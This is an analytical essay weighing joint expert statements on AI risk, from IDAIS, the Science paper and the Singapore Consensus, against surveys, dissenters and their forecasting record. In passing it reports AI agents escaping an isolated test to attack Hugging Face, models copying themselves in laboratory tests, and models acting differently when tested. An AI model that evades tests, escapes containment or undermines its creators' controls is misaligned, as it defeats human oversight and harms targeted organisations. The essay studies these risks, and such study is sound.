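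| Governments should be ready to halt dangerous AI development | 70% against halting AGI research until it is fully controllable (AAAI) | Not asked directly |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety, auditors inside companies, a speed limit on capabilities | None | Not asked |

The result on safety research is stronger evidence than the same request from the *Science* authors or the Singapore contributors, because most of AI Impacts' respondents don't work on safety and more money for safety might mean less for them. But it doesn't show whether they would support spending a third of the budget on safety. If safety gets about 2% of the effort now, someone who wants 5% could also tick "much more".

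The result on viruses needs more caution. No biologist helped write the *Science* paper, and AI Impacts' respondents aren't biologists either, so their concern doesn't supply the missing expertise in biology.

The question about explosive progress is very close to the subject of the September paper. AI Impacts asks whether a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI systems do nearly all research and development. Respondents have been split on this for years, so a co-author who takes an intelligence explosion seriously holds a common view, though many respondents think one is unlikely.

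The claim that "experts" support these documents is hardest to defend in the bottom two rows, which cover the proposals. These are the most specific part of the documents, and survey researchers have hardly asked about them. AAAI's result on halting research is a poor substitute, because Bengio and colleagues want governments to be *able* to stop a dangerous project. That is a much weaker demand than stopping all work on AGI until someone has solved the control problem, and a researcher could easily favour the first and oppose the second.

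Conveners could help by asking their own contributors survey questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reprints one from Field's survey, which asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers, from never to as fast as possible. The Singapore participants could answer it anonymously in a few seconds, and readers could then compare their answers with those of the rest of the field.

### The Singapore agenda and what it ranks

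Research priorities should be easier to agree on than probabilities of doom. In the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, Tegmark and colleagues sorted technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how dangerous an AI system is, including benchmarks, forecasts of its effects on society, and secure arrangements that let outside auditors test a model without being able to steal it.
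- **Development** covers ways to build a system that behaves as intended. Researchers have to specify the behaviour they want, design a system that should produce it, and verify that it does.
- **Control** covers what happens after release, such as monitoring a system and intervening when it misbehaves.

In 2026 Casper and Mindermann added societal resilience as a fourth area. They explain that the growth in incidents of misuse and malfunction showed that society needed to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent harm. The new area covers tracking AI systems in use across the economy, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify an agent and trace its actions.

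Much of this was already in the first edition, where Tegmark and colleagues listed both "AI ecosystem monitoring" and "societal resilience research" under the topic of control, so the change partly gave existing topics more prominence. The companion report on AI agents was a bigger addition. It sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it, and states that some have much better evidence behind them than others.

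Before the second edition, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub held a workshop, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, where outsiders could criticise the first edition. The organisers invited people who had never read it and promised to discuss which priorities remained urgent. The event page showed 38 people attending the workshop, which was a discussion rather than a survey.

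The agenda sets some priorities, but not in a way that would help someone with a limited budget. The 2026 edition translates the research into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, and lists the directions that "experts judge most urgent" in each. About 35 directions are described this way, so two contributors could rank them in opposite orders and both agree with the document.

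*Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) ranks 105 research areas using ratings from 53 specialists. The specialists rated the areas on how important they were and how much progress extra work was likely to bring, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception ranked near the top, as did the oversight of AI agents.

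Most of the 53 specialists belonged to the same community that writes the joint documents, and 53 is a small number to cover 105 areas. But their ratings could have turned out differently, and a funder can use them to choose between two projects. The areas they ranked highest also appear in the Singapore agenda, but this overlap is less impressive because the agenda includes nearly everything else as well.

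Agreement on a long list still shows that no influential group, including Chinese companies and Western campaigners, considered any of the topics pointless or dangerous enough to hold up publication. That may be all a government needs to decide whether safety research is a respectable thing to fund, but it would learn more from the 53 specialists about which research to fund.

### The dissenters

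Some well-known researchers reject the premises that most of the joint documents share, and a survey percentage doesn't convey why.

Yann LeCun has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, won't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn from text without understanding the physical world and can't plan properly. He thinks researchers will need a different design, and that it is premature to work out how to control superhuman machines before they have one. He compares this to demanding safe transatlantic jets before anyone has invented the turbojet. Engineers made jet engines reliable by building them and fixing the faults, and he expects the same with AI. He also denies that intelligent machines would want to dominate people. He argues that the human desire for power comes from evolution, whereas engineers will choose machines'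 goals and can build in limits.

Hinton and Bengio respond to the last point by arguing that a machine without an instinct for power could still seek control, because control is useful for most goals. LeCun may be right about language models, but his point is less reassuring than it once was. Agents built on such models broke into Hugging Face, which was a serious problem for the company whether or not the agents understood physics.

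Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection, about speed. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI may become as important as electricity, but expect its effects to take decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, then people and organisations have to change how they work, and each step limits how fast AI can have an effect. Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and airlines don't adopt a tool just because it scores well on a test.

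They also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, since even a very capable system can do only what people give it the access and authority to do. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They respond to the argument that competition will force companies to remove human oversight by saying that this varies by industry. For example, careful self-driving car companies have done better than reckless ones.

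They therefore advise making society resilient rather than restricting who can build advanced AI, because restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them fails. They would also put many defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but the email system that delivers thousands of copies often can.

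The September co-authors would reply that AI research may be the exception to slow adoption. An AI company doesn't need a hospital board's permission to use its own model on its own computers, and it has strong reasons to do so quickly. This seems to be the weakest point in the normal-technology view, at least for progress inside the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument remains strong beyond the laboratories, because it is less clear that very fast progress inside them would produce equally fast changes elsewhere.

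Singapore's new fourth area is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The conveners reached it by counting incidents, while they reasoned from how technologies spread. Because the two groups have such different expectations, their agreement on preparing society for failures is better evidence for that policy than another signature from someone already worried about losing control.

### When opponents write together

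Daniel Kahneman, a co-author of the *Science* paper, promoted what he called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together instead of attacking each other's papers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with AI risk in 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024).

It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the participants read and debated each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind.

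| Group | Median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group began with a probability 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended with one about 170 times as high. Weeks of argument brought the two groups hardly any closer to agreement. They didn't find a good short-term test either. The best candidate was whether independent evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and even that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

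But the exercise did show where the two groups disagreed. Their estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at roughly 40% and 30%. They differed mainly about speed and how much evidence a prediction of something unprecedented requires. If only the worried group had written the paper, readers would have seen 11 authors who appeared to agree.

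*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) had the more modest aim of finding statements that both sides could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and humanity may lose control within a few years. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that transparency and outside audits are useful. Both sides thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

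Why should this short list of opponents impress a reader more than a long list of allies? Suppose an opponent would endorse a claim with a probability of 40% if it is true and 10% if it is false. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. With the invented probabilities of 95% and 90% used earlier, an ally's endorsement has a ratio of about 1.06. Then

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{26} \approx 4$$

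so it would take 26 allies, all judging independently, to match one opponent. (The opponent's probabilities are invented too.)

This arithmetic applies only to claims that an opponent might well have rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad is informative because they doubt that anything like it is coming, while Kokotajlo's agreement is expected. On the claim that AI will be normal until strong AGI arrives, Kokotajlo's agreement is informative and theirs is expected.

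Opponents who set out to find common ground can keep drafting statements until both sides accept some of them, which creates a problem similar to unreported refusals. If they try 40 false statements and each has a 10% chance of being accepted by the other side, about four will be published. Readers would learn more from the published statements if the two sides also published the ones they rejected.

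This text supports only part of the September 2026 paper. The paper calls for visibility into automated AI research, and prominent sceptics had accepted something close to that ten months earlier. Their agreement is better evidence than the support of the seven people who had also signed the *Science* paper. A speed limit on capabilities has no such support, and Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restriction suggests that they would oppose one. The two sides also did not settle how likely strong AGI is in the next few years. A government can start collecting reports from AI companies without an answer to that question, but it would need one to decide whether slowing the companies down is worthwhile.

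## How the documents' claims and proposals have fared

A group's track record is more direct evidence of its reliability than how organisers chose the authors or how far those authors think alike. If 25 friends from one department keep making forecasts that come true, their next forecast deserves attention, even if their agreement is worth only a few independent judgements. Diversity doesn't make a group from 25 fields reliable if it keeps getting things wrong. The IDAIS statements and the *Science* paper date from 2023 and 2024, so readers can now check some of their claims.

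The first IDAIS signatories made a forecast when they wrote that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons, and a factual claim about the present when they wrote that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters. Both can be checked against evidence. The signatories also asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This is a recommendation, so it can't be proved false, but readers can check whether anyone followed it.

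### The five IDAIS statements

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, helped host the first meeting, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full statement. The signatories believed AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades" and asked governments to register models above a certain capability, track incidents and require independent audits. They also wanted red lines, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

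IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing five months later, proposed five red lines, covering self-copying, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. To enforce them, countries would adopt common rules, and an international audit would check each country's rules. Companies from a country that failed the audit could lose access to the world market.

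IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, is mostly about institutions. It has three main proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on registering models, reporting incidents and making contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response.
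- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, if its capabilities exceeded set thresholds. The thresholds would sit below the red lines, to give early warning, and weaker models would need only limited testing.
- **Verification.** Researchers would develop ways for a state to check what developers, and eventually other states, say about their AI systems. Examples are audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips.

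The Shanghai signatories of 2025 repeated much of this, calling for safety assurance, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, points out in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier statements had mostly put the dangers in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' controls.

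The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The full text of its statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news item from the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded. This time the signatories concentrated on people who misuse AI and mentioned loss of control only briefly, at the end. They asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, require tests before developers release models with advanced hacking abilities, and make DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. They also made an unusually definite forecast that people with few resources "will gain access" to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

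The signatories wrote "may soon" in 2023, "already" in 2025 and "will" in 2026. They took a bigger risk of being wrong each time, which makes the later statements more useful for judging how accurate the signatories' claims are.

### Have AI systems crossed the Beijing red lines?

The red lines in the Beijing statement are rules rather than predictions, so an AI system that crosses one doesn't make the statement true. But the signatories presumably chose things they thought AI might one day do, so it is still worth checking whether any AI system has crossed one.

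| Red line | Nearest evidence by October 2026 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help | Models copied themselves in laboratory tests; AI does a growing share of AI research, with people's approval | Partly |
| No AI system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence | OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission | Too vague to say |
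| No AI system should "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Several companies couldn't rule out that their models would help novices | Unclear |
| No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Partly |
| No AI system should "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would cross the other lines | Some models behave differently when they can tell it is a test | Not shown |

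The evidence on copying comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two openly available models could make working copies of themselves. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so it is debatable whether this happened "without explicit human approval". Xudong Pan, the first author, later signed the Shanghai statement.

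Three of the five lines depend on an undefined adverb. One person could say that the agents' unauthorised internet access "unduly" increased their power, and another could call it a minor breach during a test. The line on cyberattacks is clearer, but an attack crosses it only if it causes serious financial losses or something equally bad. The break-in shows that AI agents can attack a real company without anyone telling them to, but not how much damage they could do.

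"Not shown" is the most reassuring entry possible in the deception row, but it is only slightly reassuring, because a system that consistently fooled its designers about its abilities would leave them no evidence of it.

### Which claims came true

The next table covers nine forecasts and factual claims from the IDAIS statements and the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues.

| Claim | Document | What happened by October 2026 | Result |
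|---|---|---|---|
| AI may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction | Oxford, 2023 | Companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule this out for biological weapons; there is no publicly known attack of this kind | Partly borne out |
| AI assistants increasingly automate the programming that AI progress depends on | *Science*, 2024 | According to Anthropic, AI writes over 80% of its approved code | Borne out |
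| AI systems might behave differently when someone is testing them | *Science*, 2024 | This has become more common | Borne out |
| AI "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges" | *Science*, 2024 | OpenAI's agents left an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face | Borne out |
| AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid human intervention | *Science*, 2024 | No publicly known case outside the laboratory | Not borne out |
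| AI may outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next | *Science*, 2024 | The authors don't name the domains, and there are 13 years left | Too vague to score |
| Catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" | Venice, 2024 | No event could contradict this | Too vague to score |
| Some AI systems can and do undermine their creators' controls | Shanghai, 2025 | The signatories cited examples, and the Hugging Face incident followed a year later | Borne out |
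| People with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year | London, 2026 | Attempts, but no clear case; the year ends in April 2027 | Not borne out yet |

The control claim is the most impressive success. In May 2024, AI agents could barely finish simple tasks on a computer, and just over two years later a large group of agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Xiao Qian, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that incidents involving the most advanced systems are becoming more frequent. But outsiders were able to investigate the Hugging Face attack afterwards, while the *Science* paper's main concern was an irreversible loss of control. The paper correctly predicted trouble, but nobody yet knows whether it can become that severe.

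Bengio and colleagues warned that AI systems, like people, might behave differently when being evaluated, which would make safety tests misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among its main findings and concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Bengio chairs that report, so a sceptic might reasonably want confirmation from another source too.

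The programming claim was already true when it was made, and the trend has continued. Most of the evidence for how far it has gone comes from AI companies. Anthropic's figure for code is also a poor measure of progress, because a company can produce much more code without improving its models any faster. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research is done by AI is more relevant, but outsiders can't easily check it.

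The copying claim can fairly be counted as a failure so far. It is too early to call it wrong, because it is about what "future" systems "might" do and has no date. But the control claim also has a "may" in it, and a scorer who excuses vague claims when they fail shouldn't credit them when they succeed.

### The London forecast

The London forecast leaves two key terms undefined, which weakens it as a test of the group's judgement, though its deadline and strong wording should make it the best one. The signatories don't say which "state-level" capabilities they mean. If an amateur used AI to find one serious flaw in a web browser next month, some people would say the forecast had come true, and others would say that only something like a blackout would count. The signatories also say that "significant damage is likely in the coming year" without defining "significant".

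The forecast was also easier to make than it looks. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. By the time the London meeting began ten days later, anyone who followed the news could see that other developers might soon have similar models, and that malicious people might get access to some of them.

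The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made much the same prediction. On 22 June they jointly warned that advanced AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). If the London forecast comes true, the agencies will deserve credit as well.

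The evidence so far points in the predicted direction, but it doesn't confirm that attackers with few resources can use AI to carry out whole attacks. In a white paper published in July, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) states that criminal and state-linked groups are trying to do this, but an attempt is not evidence of success, and state-linked groups are not short of resources. The Hugging Face attack doesn't confirm the prediction either, because the attackers were AI agents belonging to one of the best-funded AI companies in the world.

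### A third of the research budget

The proposal to spend a third on safety is the documents' most distinctive recommendation. It appeared in the Oxford statement and the first version of the *Science* paper in October 2023, then in the Beijing statement and the published *Science* paper. It was less prominent in later statements. One version of the Venice text sets the eventual size of the international research funds at a third of spending on AI research and development, but the copy quoted here has "a significant fraction". The London signatories ask governments to fund "sustained safety research" without specifying a share.

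Nobody seems to know how much companies spend on safety, because they don't publish the figure. The nearest measured figure is still the estimate in the *Science* paper that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, but publications are a poor guide to budgets. Safety's share of spending could be lower than its share of papers, because AI companies publish safety research more readily than work on making models more capable, much of which they keep private. It could also be higher, because testing a large model is expensive and may produce no paper.

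A company that spent 2% on safety would have to multiply its safety budget by about 17 to reach a third. A third of OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have been about $570 million, based on the figures Ho and Whitfill used.

OpenAI came closest to adopting the idea, before any of these documents appeared. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with its work, that it had never received close to that much. So even a public promise of a specific share is hard to rely on unless outsiders can check it. Neither the *Science* paper nor the IDAIS statement explained how anyone would measure the third it asked for. A company could probably get much closer to a third by relabelling engineers who already work on making models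 more reliable.

### What governments and companies adopted

Other proposals have done better.

| Proposal | Nearest thing anyone adopted | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers register or report their most powerful models | A US executive order, revoked in January 2025; the EU's AI Act | The order came out the day before the Oxford statement; EU negotiators settled their text in December 2023 |
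| Have companies promise specific safety measures if models reach dangerous capabilities | A pledge by 16 companies at the Seoul summit | The day after the *Science* paper, seven months after its preprint |
| Require incident reporting and protect whistleblowers | A California law | September 2025, over a year after the *Science* paper |
| Give outside auditors access to the companies | Voluntary agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI | 2026, almost three years after the Oxford statement |
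| Limit access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview | Ten days before the London meeting |
| Have the US and China coordinate on AI risks | An agreement to start official talks | A month after the London meeting |

Several of these measures are weaker than what the papers proposed. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require full access for auditors from the start of a model's development. California's law doesn't require outside audits, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 comes a little closer. Developers who sign it agree to have independent experts evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but signing is optional.

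The talks between the US and China are also at an early stage. Xiao reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to them in May 2026, after two years without official AI dialogue between the two governments. In September, according to Axios, the governments announced a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Neither side has yet agreed to a red line like those the scientists proposed in Beijing.

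Some proposals appear to have made no progress. There is no international audit that countries must pass before selling AI abroad, and no global fund for verification research on the scale that the Venice signatories wanted. This may be partly because most governments have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations before a United Nations dialogue on AI in summer 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most participating groups ranked safety first. Only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first.

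### Did the documents cause any of this?

The dates in the table rule out some influence. A statement published on 31 October 2023 can't have caused an executive order signed the day before. Anthropic had started limiting access to Mythos Preview before the London signatories recommended such limits, so the scientists were following the company. Sixteen companies can't have negotiated a pledge in response to an article in *Science* published only the day before, although some of their staff had probably read the preprint.

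Influence is hardest to judge when the timing fits. The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) the next day. The plan's safety provisions, as listed by Concordia AI, include risk testing, emergency response and more money for safety research, all of which also appear in IDAIS statements. But these ideas are common, and officials would not have written a plan with 13 proposals overnight. If any IDAIS statements influenced the plan, they were probably earlier ones.

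Xi's speech in July 2026 is a similar case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, quotes it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, which sounds a lot like the Venice proposal. But MIRI also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, asking for risk warning and response mechanisms in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting. Chinese officials were already using this language, so the scientists may have borrowed it from them.

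A statement from an official that names a document and says what it changed would be better evidence. The clearest example is *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It names the Oxford and Beijing statements and says that such texts "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", meaning talks between governments. It doesn't say which negotiations, or how. Its source for this is a paper on US–China dialogues whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so the ITU seems to be repeating a judgement by someone close to the organisers.

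The organisers' own accounts have the same limitation. FAR.AI, which helped start the meetings, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement. That may well be true, but officials are usually polite to Turing Award winners, so it is weak evidence that they support the statement.

Unusual proposals are the best test of influence, because a government that adopts one is unlikely to have thought of it independently. Registration, audits and incident reporting are standard in aviation and medicine, so officials could have thought of applying them to AI on their own. The proposal to spend a third of the research budget on safety is unusual, and no government has adopted it.

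The people may have had more influence than the papers. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the Venice statement, co-led the expert report that California's legislators drew on for their law. MIRI lists Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, all IDAIS signatories, among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. This doesn't prove that signing a statement gave them influence, since governments probably asked them for advice because they were eminent, which is also why the organisers invited them to sign.

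### How much does the record prove?

Four of the nine claims came true and one clearly hasn't so far, leaving aside the partial success, the two vague claims and the London forecast. How far should this raise a reader's opinion of the authors? Suppose that 80% of a reliable group's claims come true, and 60% of an unreliable group's do, since even an unreliable group makes some easy predictions. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is

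$$\frac{0.8^{4} \times 0.2}{0.6^{4} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6$$

A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 61% confident that the group is reliable. Two of the successes, the control claim and the Shanghai claim, depend heavily on the same incident at Hugging Face. Counting them as one lowers the ratio to about 1.2 and the reader's confidence to 54%. It would take about 33 independent forecasts on average to distinguish these two kinds of group with a ratio of 20, many more than the documents offer.

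Hindsight also makes the record look better. Now that the Hugging Face incident is well known, readers naturally take "unprecedented control challenges" as a prediction of something like it. If asked in 2024 what would count as a control challenge, the *Science* authors might have described something much worse, or something so mild that it had already happened. The record also depends on which claims are chosen. The *Science* paper lists dozens of things that AI could do, including taking control of the computer systems behind banking, the media and the military. A table that included more of these would show more failures, although most of them have no deadline either.

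The more basic problem is the lack of a comparison between joint and solo predictions. Some people made similar predictions alone, and earlier. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their goals were. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* by himself in 2021. He anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. These predictions are at least as specific as any in the joint documents. But thousands of people make predictions about AI, and readers remember the ones who got it right.

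A sceptic who predicted in 2023 that AI would cause no mass-casualty disaster in the next three years has been right so far, and so has one who expected hospitals and airlines to adopt AI slowly. The worried experts seem to have done better on technical progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert seems to have underestimated it, while Bengio and colleagues told governments to prepare for sudden breakthroughs. But they gave no numbers, so it is impossible to say how much more accurate they were.

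Forecasters usually settle such contests with the Brier score. If someone gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose the London signatories meant 90% by "will", and a sceptic gives the same event 30%. If it happens by April 2027, they score 0.01 and the sceptic scores 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and the sceptic scores 0.09. Averaged over many questions, these scores would show who was better at forecasting.

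Even if a joint group had forecast better than the sceptics, that wouldn't have shown that writing together helped. Bengio and Russell might have forecast just as well alone, and the joint text might be worse than their private opinions, since the least worried co-author limits how strong a sentence can be. To find out, organisers would have to ask each participant for private probabilities before the meeting and compare them with the group's agreed probabilities. The London forecast still has six months to run, so the Safe AI Forum could partly make up for the lack of private probabilities. It could define which capabilities would count, then ask the signatories and a few sceptics for their probabilities and publish them before April.
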